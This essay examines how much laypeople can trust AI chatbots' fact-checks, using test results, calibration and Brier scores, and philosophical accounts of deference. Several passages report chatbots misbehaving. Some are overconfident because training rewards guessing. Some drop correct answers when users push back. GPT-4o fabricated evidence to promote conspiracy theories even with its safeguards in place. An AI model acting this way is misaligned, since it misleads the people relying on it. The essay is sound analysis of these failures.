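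The 0.90 comes from a test in which GPT-4o had usually been given the answer. Every summary in the database ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and for 98% of the claims, the summaries that the model received included one of the article about that claim. Web search may have helped for a similar reason, since the search version linked to PolitiFact's own article on the claim in 46% of its answers. DeVerna and colleagues conclude that the models are limited mainly by access to the right information, rather than by how they reason about it. The experiment supports the slightly narrower conclusion that the models are good at finding a published verdict and passing it on. That is useful to someone who would never have found the article, but it is weak evidence about claims that nobody has checked yet.

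AI fact-checkers are usually less reliable on claims that have only just appeared. *Do Androids Dream of Corrective Tweets?*, a study of Grok's public verifications presented at a conference in April 2026, found that Grok was least accurate when a piece of misinformation first appeared and improved as experts weighed in. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) examined about 130,000 posts from the war of June 2025 and found inaccurate and contradictory verifications. During the same war, a rumour spread that China had flown military aid to Iran. Six days after it appeared, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, asked 11 chatbots whether data from the flight-tracking site Flightradar24 showed these flights. Six repeated the claim as fact, and the Grok and Perplexity accounts on X also rated it true.

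Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, came close to measuring the difference directly. From February 2026 its reporters asked ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models a neutral question about each claim they were checking, just before publishing their article and again afterwards. In five months they recorded 39 major errors, 33 before publication and 6 after it. For example, Grok, ChatGPT and one Gemini model mistook an AI-generated picture of a broken aeroplane window for a real photograph, but all three gave the right answer once the fact-check was online. In another case, after publication, Grok dropped a false quotation it had attributed to New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, but denied in the same answer that he was the mayor.

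Of the 33 earlier errors, 27 concerned a picture or a video. OpenAI objected that Full Fact had given the chatbots links to social media posts rather than the images, so a model could have been judging a picture it had never received. The post about the heartburn tablet, by contrast, is a written claim about a drug that researchers have studied for years. A record of mistakes about war footage should therefore worry the patient less than it would worry someone following a war on X. According to ASL19, manipulated material was far more plentiful there during the 2026 conflict in the Middle East than in earlier ones.

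### A record belongs to one version

A chatbot's record is harder to rely on than a doctor's, because a company can replace the model behind the chatbot without changing its name. Full Fact could not tell which version of Gemini the app was using, so it tested three. Google replied that these were out of date and that the Gemini website had given it the right answers on the same claims. But Google ran its tests after Full Fact had contacted it about the errors, when the fact-checks were already available for Gemini to find. Its result is encouraging for people who check a claim after fact-checks appear, but it doesn't show what the website would have answered before then.

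Goldman thinks it plausible that if some experts have proved themselves, the people they trained have comparable knowledge. A user might reason in the same way from a well-tested model to its successor from the same company, which will often be better, since new models are generally more capable. This inference is shaky, though, because the company may also have changed where the chatbot looks for information or how readily it answers "unsure". After an update, a user should test the chatbot with new questions. The old ones are less informative because the new model may have trained on the articles that revealed the answers.

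A chatbot can answer the same question differently on different days, even without an update. For Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main falsehoods about the more sensitive civic questions. But some answers presented old figures or policies as current, and some gave rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere.

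Asking a chatbot the same questions every day is a good way to check whether its answers change, but the repeated answers add little evidence about how it would do on a new question. Ten weeks of 22 daily questions produce 1,540 answers from each chatbot, yet a chatbot that has a fact right one day will tend to have it right every day. The effective sample size is therefore much closer to 22, and 22 correct answers are still consistent with an error rate of about 13%.

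### Tests made entirely of false claims

The best-known published figures come from NewsGuard's regular audits. Its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested 11 chatbots in January 2026 on 10 false claims spreading online about topics in the news. On average, the chatbots repeated the claims more than 28% of the time.

This average is hard to apply to a single chatbot because it covers ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, but also much smaller products such as Inflection's Pi. Separate results for each chatbot would be of limited help, because with only 10 claims, a chatbot that repeated none of them in the test could still repeat such claims 26% of the time in general.

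The audit also measured only how often chatbots accept false claims, and a user needs to know how often they accept true ones as well. Suppose a chatbot accepts 28% of false claims. If it also accepts 90% of true ones, its "true" verdicts have a likelihood ratio of about 3, and the probability of a claim that started at even odds rises to about 76%. If it accepts only 60% of true claims, which is also consistent with NewsGuard's figure, the ratio is about 2.

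NewsGuard and the American broadcaster NPR later designed a test that had more encouraging results. They asked chatbots and search engines about false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories and passed them on uncritically less often than the search engines did. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. The comparison with search engines is useful because people who don't ask a chatbot will often do a quick search instead, and will seldom read the original documents. A person can be right to prefer a flawed source to a worse one, but how strongly they should believe it depends on the error rates.

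### Agreeing with fact-checkers who disagree

NewsGuard and Full Fact chose their own claims, but Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand studied the requests that people actually make on X, in a paper they have revised several times. The first version covered almost 1.4 million requests to Grok and Perplexity, including 447,083 posts that tagged Grok to ask for a fact-check, according to Indicator, a publication that covers online deception. The September 2026 version, which has two more authors and a new title, *Fact-checking using AI*, covers 1,555,275. People who ask Grok lean Republican, while those who ask Perplexity lean Democratic. The February 2026 version, *@Grok Is This True?*, also reports that supporters of both parties ask more often about posts by Republicans, and that both bots rate those posts inaccurate more often, as professional fact-checkers and crowds of ordinary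 raters had done in earlier research.

To measure accuracy, Renault and his colleagues hired three professional fact-checkers to rate 188 of the posts. According to Wack and Warren, who describe the September version of the study, the Grok-3 model agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. In the February version, which used only 100 posts, the figures were 54.5% for the Grok bot and 64.0% for the fact-checkers. With 188 posts, chance can move such a figure by about seven percentage points either way, so the 1.4-point gap in the September version could easily be due to chance.

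The 57.9% figure measures how often Grok agreed with the professionals, not how often it was right. The professionals agreed with one another on only about 59% of the posts, so even a perfect fact-checker would score poorly on this measure. Suppose, for simplicity, that posts could only be rated true or false, and that each professional was right 72% of the time and made mistakes independently of the others. Two professionals would then agree on about 60% of posts, because they would both be right on 52% and both wrong on 8%. An AI that was never wrong would agree with each professional on only 72% of posts, and an AI that agreed on 57.9% would be right about 68% of the time.

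The 68% is an illustration, and Grok's real accuracy could be higher or lower. The posts may have been ambiguous enough that careful people could fairly rate them differently. In that case the disagreements aren't mistakes, and Grok may be about as good as a hired professional. Or Grok may make different mistakes from the professionals. An AI could agree with professionals as often as they agree with each other but fail on posts that any of them would have found easy, and a layperson would be much worse off relying on it. One way to tell these cases apart is to count how often the AI differed from the professionals on posts where all three of them agreed.

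The study supports the view that someone choosing between Grok and one professional's quick opinion would lose little by asking Grok. It does not show that Grok is as good as a published fact-check, because one hired person rating a post works more quickly than an organisation that phones the people involved, has an editor read the result and prints corrections.

The same project included an experiment on how 1,592 Americans respond to such verdicts. AI fact-checks improved the accuracy of their beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. But participants' reactions differed by party when they were told that the verdict came from Grok, though not with Perplexity. Since a track record is equally good evidence for Republicans and Democrats, at least some participants must have been responding to something about Grok other than its record.

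### Why the tests give different numbers

Most of the apparent contradiction between tests of chatbots comes from differences in what the testers counted. Various tests have found that chatbots repeat 28% of false claims, score 0.27 out of 1 on political claims, mostly debunk foreign propaganda, and do about as well as professionals.

Tests of AI fact-checkers can use a different mix of claims from the ones people ask about. Professional fact-checkers seldom publish a verdict of "true". Wack and Warren report that only 11% of PolitiFact's articles rate a claim true or mostly true, and that 8% of verdicts across 39 fact-checking organisations are "true". An AI that rejected every claim in such an archive would rarely reject a true one, but it would be useless to people on X, who seem to ask about true posts as often as false ones. Testers also tend to choose claims that are fooling people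 at the time, which are harder to judge than the average claim people ask about.

An AI's measured accuracy also depends heavily on the rating scale. On PolitiFact's six-step scale, a model that answers "False" where PolitiFact had "Pants on Fire" is marked wrong, even though a user would have correctly learned that the claim is false. DeVerna and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Emma Hoes and others tested GPT-3 on PolitiFact claims. The model was right nearly 70% of the time when the only choices were true and false, but on the full scale its accuracy ranged from 10% for "True" claims to 47% for "Mostly true" ones.

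The measured agreement between two bots also depends on whether mixed ratings are counted. In the February version of Renault's study, Grok and Perplexity agreed on 52.6% of the posts that both had rated. Wack and Warren found higher agreement, with Perplexity matching 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones, but their figures leave out the posts that Grok rated as mixed. In Renault's data, one bot answered "true" and the other "false" on only 13.6% of posts. On the remaining third, at least one bot chose something in between. Without those posts, the two bots agreed about 79% of the time, which is close to Wack and Warren's figures.

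Test results also depend on how questions are worded and how researchers access the model. Full Fact's reporters wrote questions that a neutral reader might ask. Someone who types "why does this tablet damage memory?" assumes that it does, and a chatbot that accepts this will make an error that "does this tablet damage memory?" might have avoided. NewsGuard asked a yes-or-no question about the cargo planes, but the question mentioned a respected flight-tracking site, which may have made the story look better sourced than it was. Researchers usually access a model through a developer channel, where web search may be off and the company's instructions may differ from those in the app. OpenAI and Google both complained to Full Fact about this, with some justification.

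The age of the tested models is another reason for caution. DeVerna and colleagues tested models from 2024 and early 2025, and the models Full Fact tested were also older than those released since September 2026. The new models are considerably more capable, so they probably make fewer mistakes on settled questions. The improvement may well be smaller on breaking news, because even a better model has little to check claims against when nobody has published the evidence.

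The testers have interests of their own. NewsGuard sells ratings of news sites and data about false claims, and its products are easier to sell if chatbots are unreliable without them. Full Fact employs fact-checkers and concludes that chatbots cannot replace them. OpenAI and Google want people to use their chatbots. These interests don't prove that anyone's figures are wrong, but they are a reason to prefer tests that outsiders can repeat. DeVerna and colleagues have published their data and code. Full Fact lists all 39 errors it found, which is more than most testers do, but it doesn't say how many answers it collected. A layperson deciding how much to trust a chatbot would want that total, because if each error counted as one wrong answer, 39 would be about 8% of 500 answers but about 2% of 2,000.

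## Reading the AI's stated confidence

An error rate is an average over many claims, so even if a tester had shown that the chatbot was wrong on 8% of claims about drugs, the heartburn patient would not know whether this verdict was one of the mistakes. But a chatbot's verdict often comes with a level of confidence, in words such as "almost certainly false" or, if the user asks for it, as a percentage. If that stated confidence were reliable, it would be more useful than an average because it would show the patient which verdicts need checking.

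### Calibration and accuracy

A source is *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that prove right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) explains the standard definition with a weather forecaster. It should rain on about 30% of the days when she forecasts a 30% chance of rain, and the same should hold for every other percentage she uses. A weaker test compares only her average forecast with the share of rainy days, so she could pass it even if her forecasts were much too high on some days and much too low on others.

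Suppose an AI gives 100 verdicts, states 95% confidence in each, and gets 80 right. It is overconfident by 15 percentage points. If it had stated 80% confidence each time, it would have been calibrated but no more accurate.

The *Brier score* measures both things at once. It is the average squared difference between the stated confidence, written as a fraction, and the outcome, which is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and a source that always states 50% gets 0.25. If a source gets 80 of 100 verdicts right and always states 95% confidence, each right verdict adds 0.0025 and each wrong one adds 0.9025, for an average of 0.1825. If it always states 80%, the average is 0.16. The difference, 0.0225, is the square of the 15-point gap between 95% confidence and 80% accuracy.

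Most of the 0.1825 therefore has nothing to do with overconfidence. It comes from being wrong 20 times with no sign of which 20. A third AI, also right 80 times, could do better by sorting its verdicts into surer and less sure ones:

| Stated confidence | Verdicts right | Gap | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% on all 100 | 80 | 15 points | 0.1825 |
| 80% on all 100 | 80 | none | 0.16 |
| 96% on 50 and 64% on 50 | 48 and 32 | none | 0.134 |

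Someone using the third AI knows which half of its verdicts to double-check. Researchers call the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones *discrimination*.

A source can be perfectly calibrated without discriminating between true and false claims. About half the posts that people question on X seem to be true, so an AI that answered "50% likely to be true" every time would be calibrated there, but its answers wouldn't help anyone tell which posts were true. An AI can even get a good Brier score by always stating the base rate. In an archive where only 10% of the claims are true, an AI that gave every claim a 10% chance of being true would score 0.09, better than all three AIs in the table. So Brier scores are comparable only when the sources judged the same claims.

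Calibration also depends on what people ask. If the invented AI stated 90% confidence in every verdict, it would be calibrated on a batch in which half the claims were true, but far too confident when it judged rumours of celebrity deaths to be true.

### When to adopt a source's percentage

A user who knows the record of the first AI in the table should be 80% confident when it states 95%. To take over a source's figure unchanged, the user has to meet a condition:

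your probability for the claim, given that the source's probability is *x*, is *x*

Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, says that you treat a source as an *expert* when you adopt its stated confidence as your own. When his local forecaster puts the chance of rain at 60%, so does he. He defers both to her information, since she knows everything relevant that he knows and more, and to her judgement of that information. Either can be faulty. For example, a drunk forecaster may have all the data and misread it.

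The other kind of failure needs a different remedy. Suppose Elga has secretly been seeding the clouds, and the forecaster, who doesn't know this, puts the chance of rain at 5%. He should not adopt her 5%, but he shouldn't ignore her either. He should believe what she would believe if she knew about the seeding. Elga calls this treating her as a *guru*:

your probability for the claim, given the source's opinions, is the source's probability for the claim, given your extra information

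The patient whose doctor had warned about the tablet is in the same position as the cloud-seeder. Say the chatbot gives the post a 10% chance of being true, and the doctor's warning multiplies the odds that the tablet affects memory by nine. If the chatbot had been given the warning and had weighed it properly, it would give even odds. The odds rule gave the same result when the patient started from the doctor's warning and then took the chatbot's estimate into account. The patient has one advantage over Elga, because typing the warning into the chatbot takes a few seconds.

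Elga thinks complete deference of either kind is rarely reasonable. If his forecaster became confident that it would rain eggplants, he would conclude that she was crazy, and he would presumably conclude the same about Zagzebski's physician with the 4,000 pills. People also can't be certain that they picked a good adviser.

Another difficulty arises when a source is unsure of its own reliability, as a chatbot appears to be when it adds that it can make mistakes. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) shows that the expert condition then leads to a contradiction. For example, you might want to defer to the better judge of two pharmacologists, each of whom is only 80% sure of being the better one. If you learn that the first is better and adopt all her opinions, you have to be only 80% sure that she is better, even though you have just learned it for certain.

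A common repair, similar to the guru condition, is to adopt the opinions the expert would have if she learned that she was the expert. Dorst and colleagues object that this allows deference to people you know to be wrong. In their example there are two possibilities, and the supposed expert always gives the true one a 20% chance. If she learned which opinions the expert holds, she could work out the truth, so the repaired condition allows deference to her, even though giving each possibility a 50% chance would be more accurate.

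"Deference Done Better" proposes that you defer to a source if, for any decision, you would rather let it decide for you using its probabilities than decide using your own. The paper proves that this is equivalent to expecting the source's estimates to be at least as accurate as yours on every reasonable measure, including the Brier score. It is also equivalent to a condition called Total Trust, which requires that, given that the source's estimate of any quantity is at least *t*, your estimate is at least *t* too.

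Nobody should defer on every subject, so Dorst and colleagues also define deference on a single question, such as tomorrow's weather. A blog post based on their paper, *Local Trust*, gives an example. Alice, a forecaster, is always right when she is certain that it will or won't rain. On a third of days she puts the chance at 75%, and it rains on 70% of those. She is slightly overconfident, so you should not adopt her 75%. But across all the days when she says 75% or more, including those when she is certain of rain, it rains exactly 75% of the time. If you must choose in advance between placing your own bets and letting Alice bet for you, you lose nothing by choosing Alice, whatever the stakes. You would do better still if you could hear her forecast and treat 75% as 70%.

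The AI that states 95% and is right 80% of the time fails this test, because its overconfidence is much larger and it has no surer verdicts to make up for it. Suppose a bet pays £1 if the verdict is right and costs £9 if it is wrong. The bet loses £1 on average, although the stated 95% implies an expected gain of 50p. If a wrong verdict costs only £1, following the AI gains 60p a bet on average. A user who knows the AI's record can therefore follow its verdict at even stakes, but has to replace the stated 95% with 80%.

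### Why chatbots sound surer than they should

Language models start out fairly well calibrated. In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text from a large collection of documents. If its probabilities were consistently too high or too low, rescaling them would improve its predictions, so training tends to remove the error. In OpenAI's measurements on multiple-choice questions, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, GPT-4 was well calibrated after this stage but less so after reinforcement learning, a later stage in which developers reward the answers they want.

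Good calibration at the first stage does not prevent mistakes. Some facts follow no pattern, such as the birthdays of people who are not famous, and a model can know them only if it has seen them. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear just once, we should expect the model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. It could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know", but later training discourages that answer.

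Kalai and colleagues blame confident wrong answers on the way developers score models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a model can reliably answer 70 of 100 multiple-choice questions and has a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the rest correctly. It scores 70 if it answers "I don't know" to the rest, and 77.5 on average if it guesses. Of the ten widely used benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose including a confidence threshold *t* in each question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 90%, the penalty is 9 points, so each one-in-four guess would lose 6.5 points on average, and the model would score higher by abstaining.

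This is a convincing account of why guessing raises test scores, but it is also convenient for OpenAI, where three of the paper's four authors worked. Even if other people's benchmarks reward guessing, a company decides what to reward in training. Whatever the cause, NewsGuard's 2025 audit found that chatbots that had declined some of its questions a year earlier answered every one, and were wrong 35% of the time. Web search may account for part of the change, since a model needs to decline less often when it can look things up.

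On many health questions, the right answer is that nobody knows yet. McNeil (2026) says in *Where does AI overstate the evidence on health?* that AI almost never gives this answer. McNeil founded Metafact, a service that answers health questions, and so has an interest in the matter, but the difference between "unknown" and "false" still matters. A chatbot can correctly report that "no study has found that this tablet damages memory" when only two small studies have looked. If it then confidently labels the claim that the tablet damages memory "false", it has overstated the evidence, even though the facts it reported are correct.

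In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) found that people overestimated the accuracy of language models' answers. Participants saw questions with a model's answer and explanation, and judged how likely the answer was to be right. Most had no expertise in the subjects, so they had to go by the wording. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the extra length did not make the answers any better.

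Ordinary users don't see the probability a model assigns to the answer it chooses. This internal measure of confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than the readers' estimates did. In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations and opened them with wording that expressed low, medium or high confidence. When the wording matched the internal measure, readers judged the answers considerably more accurately.

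The size of the overestimate probably doesn't carry over to everyday use. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions on which the models' confidence varied widely, so the models were right on only 50% to 63% of them, and a reader used to better answers would guess too high. The models were also old: GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o. The effect of length is more worrying for the heartburn patient, who received three fluent paragraphs and had no other way to judge them.

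### Measurements from 2026

*Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) tested how well OpenAI's GPT-4.1 could forecast whether learners would get individual steps of a problem right. On a scale from 0 to 1, its forecasts were too high by an average of 0.33 with a short prompt and 0.47 with a longer one that included more context. The forecasts had almost no correlation with which steps the learners got right (0.03 with the short prompt and 0.10 with the longer one). Yet they were fairly consistent when the researchers repeated them, with correlations of about 0.77 between runs.

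Forecasting a student's success is a different task from checking a claim, and GPT-4.1 is far behind current models, so the result doesn't justify subtracting 33 points from the confidence a chatbot states today. But it does show that a model's stated confidence can be stable, precise and almost useless, and that giving the model more background can make it more overconfident.

Full Fact looked at chatbots' confidence in a different way in the first report of its AI Trust Benchmark, the study in which staff asked the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The questions ran from simple facts to disputed civic topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. The trade publication behind Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds* puts the number of models at five. Full Fact's staff wrote reference answers and marked the chatbots' responses by hand on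 five criteria:

1. Factuality: whether the claims are accurate and represent the evidence fairly.
2. Transparency: whether the answer communicates uncertainty, admits limitations and cites good sources.
3. Timeliness: whether the information is current, and whether the chatbot recognises that its knowledge may be out of date.
4. Consistency: whether the answer stays materially the same over time and when the question is put in different ways.
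5. Civic responsibility: whether answers on democratic questions are balanced and avoid spreading misinformation.

According to the report's subtitle, chatbots "have a confidence problem". The mistakes the report found fit that description, because the chatbots gave outdated figures and incomplete accounts of regional rules without the necessary caveats. A British user who read "you need photo ID to vote" could not tell from the wording that the answer depended on where they lived and which election it was.

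Clear failures of consistency were rarer. Full Fact found a handful, including one in which a model abandoned a coherent answer altogether. Chatbots also varied in how openly they attributed claims to sources. The Open Data Institute (ODI), which built a much larger benchmark of questions about British public services, was more critical and referred to "high levels of inconsistency" in current systems.

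None of this measures calibration, which would require testers to record a stated probability with every answer and then count how many answers were right at each level. A chatbot that added "this may be out of date" to every answer might score well on transparency, but the warning wouldn't help readers identify the answers that were out of date. Full Fact plans further reports over the coming year, and a table showing how often answers were wrong with and without a warning would be a valuable addition. Its staff have already done the marking needed to produce one.

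### Asking again

A layperson can't see a model's internal probabilities, but can get some sense of its confidence by asking the same question several times. Kalai and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The right date is in autumn. Any one of these answers would have looked like knowledge, but the disagreement among them showed that the model was guessing. Researchers have used this kind of inconsistency to detect invented answers automatically.

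How much it helps to ask for a true-or-false verdict repeatedly depends on why the AI makes mistakes. Suppose the invented AI knows the answer to 80 claims out of 100 and in effect tosses a coin on the other 20, so that it gets 90 right in total. If the user asks about every claim three times, the three verdicts will agree on the 80 known claims and, by luck, on about 5 of the others. About 97% of these 85 unanimous verdicts will be right. On the remaining 15 claims the verdicts will differ, and the user will know that the AI is guessing.

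Now suppose instead that the AI's ten mistakes are falsehoods it picked up in training and repeats every time. All 100 claims then get three matching verdicts, and the user is still at 90%, having learned nothing from the extra questions. GPT-4.1's steady but poor forecasts were closer to this case. So were the answers when Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". It answered two or three every time, and the right number is one. (DeepSeek's reasoning model, which spells the word out first, counts correctly.)

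If the AI changes its verdict when asked again, that is a strong reason to lower one's confidence in the answer, while a repeated verdict is a weaker reason to raise it. Agreement is the weakest evidence on popular myths, because they appear many times in a model's training data. Repeating the question is more informative if the user also asks for a detail, such as the date of a regulator's review, because two guesses at a date will seldom match, whereas two guesses at "true or false" match half the time.

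Each attempt should be in a new conversation, because a chatbot asked "are you sure?" may change its answer just to agree with the user. According to Bot Mutiny's *Chatbots can change correct climate answers when challenged* (2026), UNESCO and University College London challenged correct answers about climate change from fifteen models, and under repeated pressure every model eventually adopted the user's error. That doesn't mean every answer changed, and few people argue with a chatbot so persistently, but it makes a changed answer during an argument poor evidence that the first answer was wrong. The same problem affects the patient's plan to treat the chatbot as a guru by telling it about the doctor's warning. If the verdict changes, the chatbot may have weighed the warning or may just be agreeing with the patient. Asking in a new conversation, with the warning described neutrally as one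 doctor's opinion, makes mere agreement less likely.

Asking again a few days later is a different test, because new evidence may have appeared by then, as it did when Full Fact published its fact-checks during its earlier trial.

### Asking for a probability, and for what would change it

Readers interpret "very likely" differently, so it helps to ask the AI for a percentage, which the user can check. The evidence on the accuracy of these percentages is mixed. Steyvers and colleagues, summarising earlier experiments, report that models can give well-calibrated percentages on short factual questions, and that prompting the model to reason through the possible answers works better than just asking for a rating. But stated percentages have been less accurate than the model's internal probabilities.

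A user who already records an AI's verdicts can also record its stated confidence and check whether it is accurate. Suppose the AI gave twenty verdicts with 95% confidence. The chance that four or more are wrong is less than 2% if such verdicts are right 95% of the time, but about 59% if they are right 80% of the time. Four mistakes in twenty are therefore good evidence of serious overconfidence, and the user should treat that AI's "95%" as something like 80%. Twenty correct verdicts are weaker evidence that the stated confidence is accurate, because an AI that is right 90% of the time would get all twenty right about 12% of the time.

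Users can also tell the chatbot to give a verdict only if it is more than 90% sure, a threshold that Kalai and colleagues propose for benchmarks. Wrong answers can lose points on a benchmark but not in an ordinary chat, so the instruction is much less certain to have any effect there. DeepSeek-V3 gave its three birthdays even though the question asked for an answer only "if you know".

The patient could also ask the chatbot what evidence would change its verdict, though the case for this rests more on argument than on experiment. A useful reply would name something the patient can look up or already knows, such as a recent review by the drug regulator or a warning about people who have taken the tablet for years. If the patient has taken it for ten years, the chatbot's first verdict may have been about a different situation. But a chatbot that guessed its verdict can still list plausible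 conditions for changing it, just as it can give plausible reasons for it.

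## Judging the AI by its arguments

The heartburn patient received three paragraphs of reasons with the verdict, and many people judge an answer by whether its reasons sound good. Goldman describes two ways an expert's argument can justify a listener in believing its conclusion. In *direct argumentative justification*, the listener has good reason to believe the premises and can see that they strongly support the conclusion. In *indirect argumentative justification*, the listener can't assess the premises, but infers from how well the speaker argues that the speaker probably knows the subject and so is probably right.

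### Following the steps or watching the performance

Direct justification doesn't depend on who is speaking. Suppose a post says that a fund is back where it started after falling by 50% and then rising by 50%. The chatbot replies that £100 would have fallen to £50 and then risen to £75. Anyone who can do the sum now knows the post is wrong, and would know it just as well if the chatbot were wrong about everything else.

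Few arguments about drugs are like that. Say the chatbot's case has four premises: the regulator reviewed the evidence in March, the studies behind the scare did not adjust for earlier illness, a later study did adjust for it, and that study found no memory loss. The patient can look up the review but has to take most of the rest on trust. If the patient is 90% sure of each premise, and the doubts are independent, the chance that all four are true is only about 66%. The patient must still judge how strongly the premises support the conclusion, and Goldman thinks novices are badly placed to do that too.

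Indirect justification requires less of the listener. Goldman calls it an inference to the best explanation. If one expert rebuts every objection and the other can't, greater knowledge would explain the difference. But good coaching would explain it too. Goldman cites Scott Brewer's warning that demeanour is an especially poor guide where there is a lucrative market for it. Brewer's examples are ancient Greece, when the sophists taught rhetoric for money, and legal systems in which each side presents its own case.

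Under the odds rule, answering every objection is evidence that a source is right only if the source does so more often when it is right than when it is wrong. If human experts answer every objection 60% of the time when they are right and 20% of the time when they are wrong, a full set of answers has a likelihood ratio of 3. If DuVall is right that a chatbot almost always has an answer, its ratio is close to 1. Persuasion experiments come close to testing this, because the researchers decide which side the AI argues.

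### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

The most hopeful evidence comes from people who believe conspiracy theories, whom few expected to listen. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and give their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo, instructed to change their minds, then replied to that evidence over three rounds, which took about eight minutes. A control group discussed an unrelated topic with the AI.

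Among people who argued with the AI, belief fell by 21% in the first experiment and 19% in the second, compared with 1% and 3% in the control groups. In the first experiment, 27% of those who argued with the AI ended up below the midpoint of the belief scale, compared with 2% of the control group. Two months later, their belief had not risen again. This result holds even if we assume that everyone who skipped the follow-up had returned to their old view.

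Psychologists had often explained conspiracy beliefs by the needs they satisfy, such as a wish for certainty. If that is right, facts would do little to change those beliefs. Costello and colleagues suspected instead that earlier corrections had failed because they were too general to address each believer's own evidence. A professional fact-checker reviewed a sample of 128 of the AI's claims and rated 127 of them (99.2%) true.

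People moved towards the truth after hearing mostly true statements. But they can't have checked many of those statements in eight minutes, and those who already trusted AI and institutions moved further, which suggests that people relied partly on the source. The experiment also can't show whether good arguments persuaded them or whether any fluent arguments would have, because the AI only argued against the theories.

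### Talking people into them

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, report four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence in it, and the researchers kept only those who answered between 25 and 75 out of 100. An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true. The researchers then randomly assigned the AI to argue for or against each participant's theory. In every experiment but the third, the AI's instructions allowed it to invent evidence.

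The first three experiments used versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o:

| Model | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Fall when it argued against | False claims when arguing for | False claims when arguing against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 13.6 points | 12.1 points | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Standard | 11.9 points | 12.9 points | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Standard, with an instruction to be truthful | 4.6 points | 11.0 points | 5.9% | 4.0% |

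In the first two experiments, the AI was about as good at promoting the theories as at refuting them, and the small differences could easily be due to chance. OpenAI's safeguards had almost no effect. The standard model argued for the conspiracy in 97% of the conversations where it was told to, and against it in 99% of the others. The fact that it argued for a side was therefore almost no evidence that the side was true, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.02.

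One participant in the second experiment was 49% confident that the government spreads chemtrails to control behaviour. (Chemtrails are supposedly chemicals released by aircraft, but the trails people see are condensation.) After GPT-4o argued for the theory with fabricated evidence, the participant's confidence rose to 99%. It fell to 10% after a second conversation, in which GPT-4o rebutted the false claims.

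Everyone who had heard the case for a theory received such a correction. In the first experiment, the correction lowered belief in the theory by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level, so the damage was easy to undo. But participants had a good reason to believe the second AI over the first, because the researchers told them the first had probably misled them, whereas someone at home would have to find that out without help.

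The misleading AI also made a better impression. In the first experiment, participants rated the strength of its arguments 4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84 for the AI that argued against the theory. They also said it gave them more new information and was more collaborative, and their trust in AI rose more. They rated the two about equally unbiased. Ratings in the second experiment were similar. This may be partly because participants already half-believed the theories, so the misleading AI was agreeing with them. Invented evidence is also bound to be new to them.

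A pooled analysis in the same paper seems to show the opposite. It includes only conversations in which the model argued the side it was given, and it favours the AI that argued against the theories by 0.23 standard deviations. The main text does not explain the discrepancy. Excluding the other conversations can't fully explain it, because there were hardly any in the first two experiments. If the analysis weights all participants roughly equally, the last two experiments must have favoured the debunking AI by about three-quarters of a standard deviation to outweigh the first two. A reversal that large is possible, since the third experiment added the truth instruction and the fourth used newer models, but a mistake in coding the ratings would also produce one.

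On either reading, the ratings are a poor guide. With a gap of 0.23 standard deviations, a random participant who had talked to the debunking AI would give a higher rating than a random participant from the other group only about 56% of the time. With the gap in argument ratings from the first experiment, the misleading AI would get the higher rating in about 59% of such pairs.

Very large changes of mind are slightly more informative. In the first experiment, 16% of people shifted by at least 40 points when the AI argued against the theory, and 7% did when it argued for it. If we treat all the theories as false, a shift that large is about 2.3 times as likely when the AI argues for the right side as when it argues for the wrong one. This is weaker evidence than it may feel like to someone who has just changed their mind completely, and the chemtrails participant moved 50 points in the wrong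 direction.

People seemed harder to mislead when they were asked what they would say in public. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote an imaginary social media post about the theory before and after the conversation. The case against the theory changed their posts a great deal, while the case for it had little effect. Asking yourself whether you would repeat a claim under your own name may be a slightly better test than asking whether the AI has convinced you.

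### A model that refuses

The fourth experiment tested four newer models: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote the conspiracy theories, while the other three largely complied.

A refusal like this gives arguments back some of their value as evidence. If a model argues only for claims it classifies as true, then its arguing for a claim is evidence for that claim. The strength of that evidence depends on how often the model is right, so the user still has to rely on its track record. GPT-5.2's refusals also mostly concerned false conspiracy theories, some as famous as the faked moon landing. A model can easily identify these as false, but may miss a false claim about a heartburn tablet.

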